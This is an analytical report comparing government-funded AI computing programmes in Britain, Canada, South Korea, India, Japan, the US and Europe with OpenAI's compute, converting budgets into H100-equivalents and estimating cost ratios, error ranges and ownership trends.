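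SiliconANGLE quotes Macron as calling the €109 billion the French equivalent of Stargate, at "the same ratio". The American sum was about 4.5 times the French one, close to the ratio of the two populations. But the French total combined pledges from many companies, while Stargate was a single project. A comparable American total would include the hyperscalers, which were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 alone. That is about six times the entire French headline figure, although some of it went to sites abroad.

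National totals are also hard to compare with a lab's budget because labs rent much of the compute that this private and state-linked money pays for. An Emirati total that includes Stargate UAE, for example, would partly overlap with OpenAI's budget.

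## National programmes in which the government pays for computing power

When a state buys AI chips itself, it usually publishes both the price and the number of chips, so the cost per H100e can be calculated with a single division. Some states instead pay part of their companies' rent for computing power, or promise to buy capacity that nobody has built yet, and these programmes are harder to convert into H100e.

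### Isambard-AI and the chip-price formula

Isambard-AI in Bristol is Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer. The government funded it at a cost of £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The operator's own description, the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, gives 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. A GH200 joins an H100-class AI processor to an ordinary one, so it counts as one H100e. Tom's Hardware's *21 ExaFLOP Isambard-AI Supercomputer Uses 5,448 GH200 Grace Hopper Superchips* converts the price to $273 million, which gives

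$273 million ÷ 5,448 ≈ $50,000 per H100e.

The chip-price formula, with $30,000 per chip and the usual factors for servers, network and discount, gives $280 million, which is within 3 percent of the actual price. However, the formula covers only hardware, and Bristol describes the £225 million as the cost of a "national facility", which may include a building. A building for these chips would cost about $95 million at $12 million per megawatt. If the price includes that, the hardware cost only about $33,000 per chip, close to what a hyperscaler paid in 2025, and the formula's estimate is too high here as well.

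The government also pays Isambard-AI's running costs, which TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* puts at roughly £75 million over five years. Spread over a life of five and a half years at 4 percent interest, the purchase costs £46 million a year, and running costs bring the total to £61 million. That is £1.29 per chip-hour, or $1.72 at $1.34 to the pound, if the chips are never idle. Neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October 2026, so buying looks like a good decision in hindsight.

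Isambard-AI supplies at most about 48 million GPU-hours a year and supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, so the average project had the equivalent of at most about five GPUs running all year. Start-ups backed by the state's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can each get up to a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is equivalent to 114 GPUs running for a year.

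### Britain's target of 420 "AI exaFLOPS"

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI. AIRR's capacity is to rise from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, but the roadmap explains the term without giving the number format.

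Isambard-AI's chips reveal the format. Dividing 21 exaFLOPS by 5,448 chips gives 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second each, almost exactly the H100's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity. The right divisor is therefore the speed with sparsity:

420 × 10^18 ÷ (3.958 × 10^15) ≈ 106,000 H100e.

Dividing by the dense speed would double the result to 212,000.

The expansion adds about 101,000 H100e. If it cost £1 billion, each H100e would cost about $13,300, roughly a quarter of the cost per H100e of Isambard-AI. A hyperscaler pays $37,000 per H100e for GB300 clusters, including the building, and at that price the expansion would cost $3.7 billion. Rubin hardware alone costs about $13,500 per H100e, so the plan is affordable only with Rubin or newer hardware, and the building would still need additional money. Most of the spending comes late, which helps the government because it can wait for newer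 hardware. Under the roadmap, investment is not expected to pass £300 million a year until 2029.

The government could also reach 420 AI exaFLOPS more easily by counting 28,000 B300s at their dense 4-bit speed, although these chips amount to only 71,000 H100e. If it reports progress in AI exaFLOPS, it should say which number format it is using.

The first addition is at Cambridge, which already had an AIRR machine called Dawn. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* announced £36 million to raise the site's capacity sixfold by spring 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the new machine uses AMD's MI355X chips. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips worth about 0.85 H100e each, so raising capacity sixfold would add roughly 4,300 H100e at $11,000 each. This estimate is rough because it assumes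 that "sixfold" refers to peak 8-bit speed. The low price is plausible for a site that already has a building and staff.

### Two British machines at £750 million each

Britain is planning two supercomputers with the same headline funding figure, so they are easy to confuse. One is for AI and belongs to AIRR. The other, in Edinburgh, is mainly for scientific simulation.

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for possible host sites from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the budget for the AI machine:

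- £150 million for new kinds of inference chip, through a promise to buy them from their developers
- £250 million for further specialised hardware
- £350 million for hardware from established suppliers, the data center and related infrastructure.

The first phase should open in early 2028 and draw up to 10 MW. The whole machine should draw 20 to 30 MW by the financial year 2029/30. If the government spent all £750 million (about $1.0 billion) on Rubin systems at a hyperscaler's prices, it would get about 56,000 H100e. These would need 22 MW of IT power, or about 26 MW for the whole facility, which is within the planned range.

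The actual figure is hard to predict because more than half the money is for specialised hardware, some of it from companies with no track record at this scale. The £350 million for established hardware and the data centre would buy at most 26,000 H100e. H100e is a poor unit for the remaining chips until someone has tested them, because they may run trained models very efficiently despite a low peak speed, or inefficiently despite a high one.

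DSIT's call did not commit the government to any spending, but part of the budget has since been committed. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported on 7 December that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai had won contracts to supply the machine. DSIT had planned to award them in the summer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's official announcement, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026), presents the contracts as support for British chip companies and 450 jobs. The purchase is therefore partly industrial policy, which may be a good use of public money, but a buyer who wanted only the most computing power per pound would probably have bought from Nvidia or AMD.

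The Edinburgh machine is further along. Construction of its site began in June 2026 and should finish in autumn 2027, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. Its funding of up to £750 million covers infrastructure, power, hardware and operating staff, according to EPCC's *Next National Supercomputing Service*. The research funding agency UKRI valued the planned contract at £275 million in a notice (2026). UKRI has since dropped that procurement on national security grounds and told readers to disregard the details, so the figure is at best weak evidence that hardware accounts for well under half of the £750 million.

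*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a long political dispute between the Labour government and its predecessor over whether anyone had allocated funds for the Edinburgh supercomputer. It puts the cost of the first stage of AIRR, which consists of Isambard-AI and Dawn, at £250 million. This is the only large sum in the British programme that has clearly been turned into working AI chips.

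### Canada's 500 megawatts

Canada's budget of November 2026 promised to help Canadian AI companies access 500 MW of "sovereign AI compute". BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) quotes the passage, which names "backstops and offtake agreements" as the tools. In an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to take a data center's output. A backstop is a promise to pay if the expected customers don't. Either makes it easier for the developer to borrow, so the government can support a data center's construction without buying chips.

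The cost of 500 MW depends on whether the figure means IT power or facility power:

IT power: 500 MW × $38 million ≈ $19 billion

Facility power: 500 MW × $30 million ≈ $15 billion.

Two Canadian figures support this range. The law firm Torys (2026) cites the investor Brookfield's estimate that each megawatt requires $10 million for construction and over $30 million for computing equipment, or about $20 billion for 500 MW. The telecom company Bell plans a 1.2 GW data center in Saskatchewan as part of a C$50 billion project. That is US$30 billion per gigawatt, at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

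With GB200 or GB300 chips, a site with 500 MW of IT power would hold about 0.6 million H100-equivalents. If the 500 MW is facility power, the site would hold 0.4 to 0.5 million. With Rubin chips, which are more likely for a site that opens in 2028, it would hold 0.9 to 1.3 million, at a cost of $16 to $23 billion.

Canada had already announced far less public money for AI computing. The OECD describes a five-year strategy worth C$2 billion, starting in 2024–25. The government later added C$0.7 billion to the part that subsidises companies' computing costs. The total of C$2.7 billion ($1.9 billion) would pay for 10 to 13 percent of the 500 MW.

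That comparison shows that Canada can't be planning to buy the capacity outright, but it could still keep its pledge through a backstop, in which the government pays only for capacity that goes unsold. At 2025 long-contract prices, 500 MW of IT power would rent for $6 to $7 billion a year. The government would owe nothing if Canadian companies rented all of it, but if a quarter went unsold, it would owe up to $1.75 billion a year, nearly as much as all the money it has announced.

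In early November that risk looked small. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit that almost nobody had capacity available at any price. Developers could choose their customers and preferred large foreign companies with good credit over small Canadian ones. But rents began to fall that month, and these data centers will open in 2028 or later. Sean Mullin, who helped design the C$2 billion strategy, told BetaKit that 500 MW would be a lot now but might be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Canada has about 300 MW of AI data center capacity today, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that BetaKit cites.

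The Logic, a Canadian business news site, had reported a year earlier that officials were considering a revenue guarantee or an offtake agreement for the government's own use. In a comparison of budgets, rent paid under an offtake agreement counts as ordinary public spending on computing, but a revenue guarantee counts only for the payments the government actually has to make.

### Canada's other computing funds

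Canada plans to pay directly for one large AI supercomputer and opened applications in April 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). The *Program guide* from ISED, the federal industry ministry, lists up to about C$890 million ($640 million) in funding over seven years from 2026–27 for design, construction and operation. If running costs take 15 percent, the programme's usual ceiling, $545 million remains. That would buy about 13,000 H100e at a small buyer's price for GB300 systems, or 30,000 at a hyperscaler's price for Rubin.

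Applications closed on 1 June 2026, and ISED wants the hardware delivered and significant services running about 18 months after it signs an agreement, so the machine is unlikely to open before 2028. The money depends on future votes in Parliament, and ISED warns applicants about recent price increases for advanced chips. Under a fixed budget, higher prices mean fewer chips, rather than the higher spending that a commitment to a number of chips would require.

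The C$1 billion AI Compute Access Fund pays part of the cloud bills of small and medium-sized companies. According to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026), the fund had committed just over C$118 million to 89 companies by late November. Under the earlier terms, it covered half of a company's costs, or 67 percent with a Canadian provider. At those rates, the C$118 million supports $127 million to $170 million of computing, enough to rent 5,300 to 7,100 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour.

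The fund now covers 80 percent of the computing bill if the provider is Canadian-owned. This helps companies with little cash and steers business to Canadian data centers. But each public dollar supports only $1.25 of computing, down from $1.50, so the same money will pay for about a sixth fewer chip-hours from those providers.

Some of Canada's AI funding buys chips only indirectly, if at all. The government has committed up to C$1.6 billion, nearly twice the budget of the public supercomputer, to shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Cohere may spend much of this on computing, but the government will own only the shares. An earlier C$240 million did go towards computing for Cohere, at an Ontario data center built by the American company CoreWeave. That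 C$240 million belongs in a total for computing, even though Canada owns none of the chips.

### South Korea's chips and its companies' chips

In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply over 260,000 chips to South Korea. Up to 50,000 were for the government, about 50,000 each for Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and about 60,000 for the internet company Naver. The public part of the agreement is therefore at most about a fifth of the total. If all the chips are Blackwells, the agreement amounts to about 660,000 H100e, including up to 127,000 for the government.

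The first public purchase is much better documented than the rest. A supplementary budget in 2025 provided 1.46 trillion won, about $1.04 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar. Three cloud companies, Naver, NHN and Kakao, were to buy and run the chips on the state's behalf: 10,080 B200s and 3,056 H200s. In H100-equivalents,

10,080 × 2.53 + 3,056 ≈ 28,600 H100e

$1.04 billion ÷ 28,600 ≈ $36,500 per H100e.

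A hyperscaler would have paid around $31,000 per H100-equivalent for a GB200 cluster, including the building. South Korea paid only a little more, at least at 2025 prices, for a purchase that included some H200s, which cost more per H100-equivalent.

For 2026, the government budgeted about 2.1 trillion won for another 15,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip, compared with $79,000 in the first purchase. Newer chip models and the rise in memory prices could both explain the increase. The purchase would add 38,000 H100e if the chips were all Blackwell, and more if some were Rubin.

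Compute Forecast's *Samsung Faces South Korea's $15.8B AI Infrastructure Push*, an article on a trade news site, reports a 2027 investment of 820.9 trillion won in AI and chips and converts it to $15.8 billion. That conversion can't be right, since 820.9 trillion won is well over $500 billion. South Korea's entire state budget for 2026 was about 728 trillion won, so the larger figure is probably the whole budget for 2027 and the smaller one the part for AI. At 1,400 won to the dollar, $15.8 billion is 22 trillion won, about twice the 10 trillion or so budgeted for AI in 2026, which fits the article's statement that the sum had almost doubled. The $15.8 billion covers semiconductors, robotics and data centers, so it doesn't show how many chips the state will buy.

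### India's hourly subsidy and Japan's grants

India subsidises the hourly rental of privately owned chips through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. The mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, of which 45.6 billion (about $520 million at 88 rupees to the dollar) is for computing. Companies offer the chips through a government portal, and the state covers up to 40 percent of the price for approved users. By late 2025 the portal listed about 38,000 chips at an average subsidised rate of 65 rupees (74 cents) an hour.

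If users pay 60 percent of the price, the full price is 108 rupees ($1.23) and the subsidy 43 rupees. The computing budget then covers

45.6 billion ÷ 43 ≈ 1.05 billion chip-hours,

which is 24,000 chips running for five years, or all 38,000 for a little over three. The average includes weaker chips, so it says little about what an H100 costs in India. Still, $1.23 was below the $1.45 to $1.95 that a one-year H100 contract cost elsewhere in October 2025. Whether providers will keep offering such prices after the increases of 2026 is doubtful, since they could earn far more by renting the same chips to other customers.

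The 38,000 chips should not be counted as a government stock, because the state pays only for approved use, and a chip listed on the portal may spend much of its time idle or in use by someone else. The 74 cents per hour excludes the taxpayer's share, so it is not the full hourly cost.

Japan subsidises private purchases of computing power. In April 2024 the economy ministry offered the cloud company Sakura Internet up to 50 billion yen towards a 100 billion yen expansion to about 10,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2027. Sakura gave the planned speed as 18.9 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit format, or about 19,000 H100e. At 154 yen to the dollar, the expansion costs $650 million, or $34,000 per H100e, of which the government pays up to $17,000.

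Japan also owns AI chips directly. Since early 2025, AIST, a national research institute, has run ABCI 3.0, a system with 6,128 H200s that is slightly larger than Isambard-AI. The economy ministry budgeted about 1.2 trillion yen for chips and AI in fiscal 2026, but that also covers semiconductor factories and model development.

### American and European public supercomputers

The US Department of Energy owns several of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost about $600 million and has 44,544 of AMD's MI300A chips. Each chip equals 0.99 H100e in dense 8-bit speed, so the machine has about 44,000 H100e, at a cost of $13,600 per H100e.

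Europe paid a similar price for JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany. It has about 24,000 GH200 chips, the same type that Isambard-AI uses. The contract for the machine was worth €273 million in October 2023, or about $12,000 per H100e. The full budget of €500 million, split equally between the EU and Germany, also covers several years of operation and comes to about $22,000 per H100e.

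Jülich therefore paid about a quarter of Isambard-AI's price per chip, although the two contracts were announced within weeks of each other. Isambard-AI's price included a building, but this explains at most part of the gap, since the hardware alone would still have cost about $33,000 per chip. Jülich's larger order helped lower its price, and suppliers probably accepted less profit to have Europe's first machine of this class as a showcase. American national laboratories have long received similar discounts. With chips as scarce as they were in 2026, other governments should base their budgets on the prices paid for Isambard-AI or in the Korean purchase.

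The Department of Energy has begun to rely on private money as well. In October 2025 it announced two systems at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle, one with 100,000 Blackwell chips and one with 10,000. Together they would have about 278,000 H100e, more than six times as many as El Capitan. But the companies are to provide part of the investment and share the computing power, so the government is buying only a fraction of this.

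In January 2023, a US federal task force recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give universities computing power and data. A pilot began a year later with capacity contributed by federal agencies and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Congress had not funded the full programme by the end of 2025, so a list of national budgets should not include the $2.6 billion.

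### Why supercomputer rankings don't convert

The TOP500, the standard list of supercomputers, ranks them by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate much larger errors, so chipmakers have given AI chips many more circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

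Isambard-AI delivers about 0.2 × 10^18 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic and is advertised at 21 × 10^18 for AI. The ratio between the two speeds varies widely by chip, as the table shows. The speeds for the three largest machines come from the TOP500 list of November 2025.

| Machine | 64-bit speed (10^18 operations per second) | H100e | H100e per 10^18 of 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
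| El Capitan, United States | 1.81 | 44,000 | 24,000 |
| Frontier, United States | 1.35 | 7,300 | 5,400 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.00 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 0.2 | 5,448 | 27,000 |

Frontier ranked second in the world, but its AMD chips date from 2021 and have no fast 8-bit mode. Isambard-AI, which TechFinitive lists in 11th place, has about a seventh of Frontier's 64-bit speed but three quarters of its H100-equivalents.

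The three machines with newer chips have similar ratios, at about 25,000 H100e for each 10^18 operations per second, but this ratio does not hold for Blackwell chips. Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the B300, so 100,000 of them would have 46 times as many H100e as Isambard-AI but a lower 64-bit peak, only about 0.13 × 10^18 operations per second. Large AI companies also rarely submit their clusters to the list, so a country's place in it is a poor measure of its computing power for AI.

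The Edinburgh machine has no H100e figure yet because that will depend on the choice of chips. AJ Bell's *UK construction work starts on £750 million national supercomputer* reports that the machine will perform at least 10^18 calculations per second, about 50 times as many as its predecessor. That speed would equal 5,400 H100e at Frontier's ratio of H100e to calculations per second, and 24,000 at JUPITER's.

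### Public programmes on one basis

In the table, "announced" means a government has named a sum or a target, "committed" means it has signed contracts or awarded grants, and "spent" means the machine is running. An asterisk marks a figure based on an assumed chip type or price, because the government has not published the number of chips. Costs per H100e for the programmes in Britain, Canada, South Korea and Japan may differ in how much of the cost of buildings they include.

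| Programme | Public money | Status | H100e | Capital cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Isambard-AI | £225 million ($273 million) | Spent | 5,448 | $50,000 |
| UK: Cambridge expansion | £36 million ($48 million) | Committed | 4,300* | $11,000* |
| UK: new AIRR machine, to 2029/30 | £750 million ($1.0 billion) | Announced, with £147 million committed | Up to 56,000* | $18,000* |
| UK: Edinburgh | Up to £750 million ($1.0 billion) | Partly committed, site under construction | Unknown | Unknown |
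| Canada: public supercomputer, seven years from 2026–27 | Up to C$890 million ($640 million) | Announced | 13,000–30,000* | $18,000–42,000* |
| Canada: Compute Access Fund | C$1 billion ($720 million) | Announced, with C$118 million committed | Rented | Not applicable |
| Canada: 500 MW pledge | No purchase sum | Announced | 400,000–600,000* | $31,000–37,000* |
| South Korea: 2025 purchase | 1.46 trillion won ($1.04 billion) | Committed | 28,600 | $36,500 |
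| South Korea: 2026 purchase | About 2.1 trillion won ($1.5 billion) | Announced | 38,000* | $40,000* |
| India: computing subsidy, five years from 2024 | 45.6 billion rupees ($520 million) | Partly committed | Rented, from about 38,000 mixed chips | Not applicable |
| Japan: grant to Sakura Internet, to 2027 | Up to 50 billion yen ($325 million) | Committed | 19,000 | $34,000, half of it public |
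| US: El Capitan | $600 million | Spent | 44,000 | $13,600 |
| EU and Germany: JUPITER | €500 million ($530 million), with operation | Machine spent, operation continuing | 24,000 | $12,000 |

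## Putting labs and governments on the same scale

OpenAI, Britain and South Korea make a good test case because each has published firm figures about its hardware. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, Britain has disclosed how many chips are in its two AIRR machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, and South Korea has disclosed how many chips it bought in its first public purchase.

### Three bases for one comparison

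Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Britain's two machines had about 6,300 H100e. South Korea's first purchase was 28,600 H100e, but it is unclear how many of those chips were running at the end of 2025. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) knew of no major AI cluster operating in South Korea as late as June 2026. Counting the whole purchase therefore favours South Korea.

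At $38 billion per gigawatt, the capital cost of OpenAI's 1.9 GW is about $72 billion, most of which its cloud suppliers paid. Britain's machines cost £250 million (about $300 million), and the Korean chips cost $1.04 billion.

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. For the same year, South Korea budgeted $1.5 billion for its second purchase. Britain's £1 billion for expanding AIRR by 2030 averages £200 million ($270 million) a year.

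| Basis | OpenAI | Britain | South Korea | OpenAI ÷ Britain | OpenAI ÷ South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 6,300 | 28,600 | 280 | 61 |
| Capital cost of that hardware | $72 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.04 billion | 240 | 69 |
| Money for 2026 | $50 billion | $0.27 billion | $1.5 billion | 190 | 33 |

Moving from H100e to capital cost changes the comparison little, because the hardware cost similar amounts per H100e: about $41,000 for OpenAI's, $48,000 for Britain's and $36,500 for South Korea's. The last row changes it more, because South Korea pays for its chips upfront while OpenAI pays rent. Spreading both Korean purchases over five and a half years at 4 percent interest gives $0.52 billion a year before running costs, which raises the ratio of OpenAI's spending to South Korea's from 33 to 95.

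The H100e ratio is the safest of the three for judging what each side can do because it doesn't depend on prices. But it requires a chip count, and a budget is a poor substitute for one. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security, lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. At South Korea's price, that budget would buy 97,000 H100e. The listed chips are equivalent to about 10,000 H100e, so most of the money probably pays for other things or for chips still to come.

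### One year against five

The most common mistake is to compare a national total for several years with a lab's spending in one. Britain's £1 billion ($1.34 billion) covers five years. Dividing OpenAI's $50 billion for one year by that total gives a ratio of 37, but dividing it by Britain's annual average gives about 190. The mistake understates the ratio by a factor equal to the number of years in the programme.

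Mixing annual and multi-year totals also distorts comparisons between countries. South Korea planned to spend $1.5 billion in a single year, more than five times Britain's annual average, even though Britain's multi-year total of $1.34 billion is almost as large.

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund is easy to misread in the same way. A top-up of C$700 million brought the fund to C$1 billion in November 2026 (Potter 2026, *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*), and the fund ends on 31 March 2030 (Faisal 2026, *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*). The roughly C$882 million not yet committed therefore has to last three years and four months, or about C$265 million ($190 million) a year. OpenAI's budget is 69 times the fund's C$1 billion total but about 260 times this yearly amount.

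Multi-year totals can be compared fairly if they cover the same period. OpenAI's plans for 2026 to 2030 total $600 billion to $856 billion, or 450 to 640 times what Britain has promised for roughly the same period. These ratios are higher than 190 because OpenAI expects its budget to keep growing.

### Combining the errors

Most of the uncertainty comes from four inputs. A site's power estimate can be wrong by a factor of 1.4. Quoted prices for a GB300 rack run from $3 million to $6.5 million, so a middle estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Counting a B300 at its 4-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed raises its H100e value by a factor of 1.5. A small buyer pays $2.74 an hour in rent, 2.2 times the roughly $1.25 per H100e-hour that a lab paid under a long contract from 2025.

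If all four errors point the same way, they multiply:

1.4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.2 ≈ 6.9.

That is unlikely if they are independent. Independent errors combine through the squares of their logarithms:

exp √(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.5 + ln² 1.5 + ln² 2.2) ≈ 2.8.

The table divides the lowest ratio for each country by these factors and multiplies the highest.

| | Ratio on the three bases | Independent errors (factor 2.8) | All errors in one direction (factor 6.9) |
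|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ÷ Britain | 190–280 | 67–770 | 27–1,900 |
| OpenAI ÷ South Korea | 33–69 | 12–190 | 5–480 |

These ranges are deliberately wide. No single row of the first table depends on all four choices, and rent matters only when converting between money and chips. The factor of 2.8 isn't a formal confidence interval, because two of the four choices are about definitions or contracts and have no probabilities attached.

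OpenAI leads both the British and South Korean programmes under every combination of errors. Its lead over Britain is more than tenfold even in the worst case, and its lead over South Korea is more than tenfold if the errors are independent. This comparison can't establish whether South Korea has a thirtieth or a seventieth of OpenAI's resources.

South Korea's purchase is clearly larger than Britain's two machines, even though the ranges for the two countries overlap. The two governments' chip counts are known, and any error in OpenAI's total affects both ratios equally. Epoch AI similarly warns that, in its estimates of chip ownership, two companies' intervals can overlap even when one company almost certainly has more.

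For OpenAI, an allowance of 1.4 is cautious, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval just fits inside it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its stock grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, it averaged about 900,000. As a rough check, this implies a price of $2.03 per H100e-hour, which is between the two rents above.

The comparison understates the lead because Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI's power figure presumably leaves out. Epoch AI thinks including these chips might add 25 percent to OpenAI's total, and at most 50 percent.

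### What a delay costs

The ratios also go out of date quickly. Some outside forecasts expect OpenAI to reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power, to about 7 million H100e. If Britain's Cambridge expansion and South Korea's second purchase were both running by then, Britain would have 10,600 H100e and South Korea 66,600. OpenAI would have about 660 times as much as Britain and 105 times as much as South Korea, even though South Korea's stock would have more than doubled.

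Large projects take longer than a year. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it grows in three years by a factor of

2^(36 ÷ 7) ≈ 35.

If a government ordered a copy of today's largest cluster and received it in three years, the largest cluster by then would be 35 times as large.

A factor of 35 is probably too high for the next three years. Epoch AI finds that the record measured in power doubles every ten months, which gives a factor of 12, and that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which gives 16. If Meta's Hyperion sets the single-site record at 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, the doubling time since November 2026 will have been between ten and eleven months. A factor of 10 to 16 therefore looks more realistic, and it is still far larger than most errors in measuring a cluster.

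Britain's new AIRR machine would have at most 56,000 H100e, 1/26 of the computing power Colossus 2 had in November 2026. It is not due to be complete until 2029/30. If the computing power of the largest system doubles every nine months, the AIRR machine might have 1/420 of it by then.

A buyer who spends a fixed budget late falls less far behind than one who receives a fixed machine late, because chips improve in the meantime. Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective per year, so the same money buys about 2.2 times as much computing power after three years. At the seven-month doubling pace, a buyer who waited three years to spend would fall behind by a factor of 16 instead of 35.

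Governments don't control all of the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the typical time from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Britain takes ten months longer than the United States, and in that time the record would grow 2.7-fold if it doubled every seven months. These are rough medians for large commercial operators, so a public project with its own tendering rules could easily take longer.

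The same paper contrasts the EU's gigafactories with Stargate Abilene. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories, and Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 GB200s, while the Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals, which it has since postponed.

### Ownership since 2019

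Three cases are too few to establish a trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) provides the best systematic evidence, covering 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. It includes only systems that were at least 1 percent as fast as the leading system when they opened. Companies owned about 40 percent of their computing power in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 percent. The rest was in systems with mixed ownership or in private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

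The public sector's leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while companies' grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of eight, which matches the change in the shares.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the computing power that fits its definition, so one large addition could shift the totals. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. Governments also announce their machines more readily than companies do, so the true public share in 2025 was probably below 15 percent. The direction of the trend looks more reliable than the exact percentages.

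The size of the gap between public and private machines depends on whether one compares computing power or cost. El Capitan, the largest public machine the study lists, had 22 percent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus but, at $600 million against $7 billion, only 9 percent of its cost. El Capitan has since fallen further behind, with about 3 percent of the computing power of the newer Colossus 2.

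Frontier systems have also grown faster than the study projected. Its projection for the leading system in June 2026 was 500,000 H100e (by 16-bit speed), but Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million by the middle of that month.

Newer data on ownership don't separate public from private. Epoch AI finds that the five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Governments and universities share the remaining 29 percent with smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and all other private owners. Epoch AI also reports that "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects backed by governments outside the United States, made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies appear to own most of those chips too.

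Public money is concentrated as well. CNAS counts 185 sovereign AI projects, but the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. These totals include both announced plans and money already spent. Outside the top group, countries rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars, whereas OpenAI planned to spend $300 million on compute about every two days in 2026.

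Data by country depend heavily on what the analyst counts:

- ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford University count of places where public clouds offer AI computing. The EU has 27, the United States 26 and China 22. On that basis the EU leads, but the count ignores size.
- Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5 percent of the world's AI computing power measured in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e. The second figure is half of Epoch AI's 10 percent, possibly because the ownership data behind it leave out smuggled chips.
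- Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Many governments did not set out to match OpenAI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) summarises supporters' arguments that public AI can provide public goods that companies neglect, add competition to a concentrated market and reduce dependence on foreign firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asks how far public computing programmes benefit the public. By that standard, a machine that supports a thousand research projects may be a success even with one 300th of a lab's computing capacity.

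Sitaraman and Parek distinguish four ways of providing public AI, which affect how much of a state's compute appears under its name in an H100e count. If a state builds and runs its own machine, all of that compute appears. If it funds a network of universities, the compute appears if the count includes the universities' clusters. If it contracts with private providers, as India does, or works through companies it controls or influences, as China does, most of the hardware appears under the companies' names. Contracting is fast but can entrench the largest firms and leave the state dependent on them, while university networks are easy to start but hard to expand to the scale of industry.

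States also have power that requires little spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over the site's life, twice what Britain spends on AIRR in an average year. A planning authority that can cause or prevent such a delay has strong bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections in return for clean energy or tax commitments, rather than subsidise a lucrative industry. Their financial model rests on many contestable assumptions, but even if the delay cost half their estimate, it would still match AIRR's average yearly budget.

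Governments combine support for computing with regulation and governance. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) reported that Canada's latest budget included both backing for 500 MW of computing and money for digital regulation and AI governance. A comparison of compute budgets leaves out the spending on regulation and governance.

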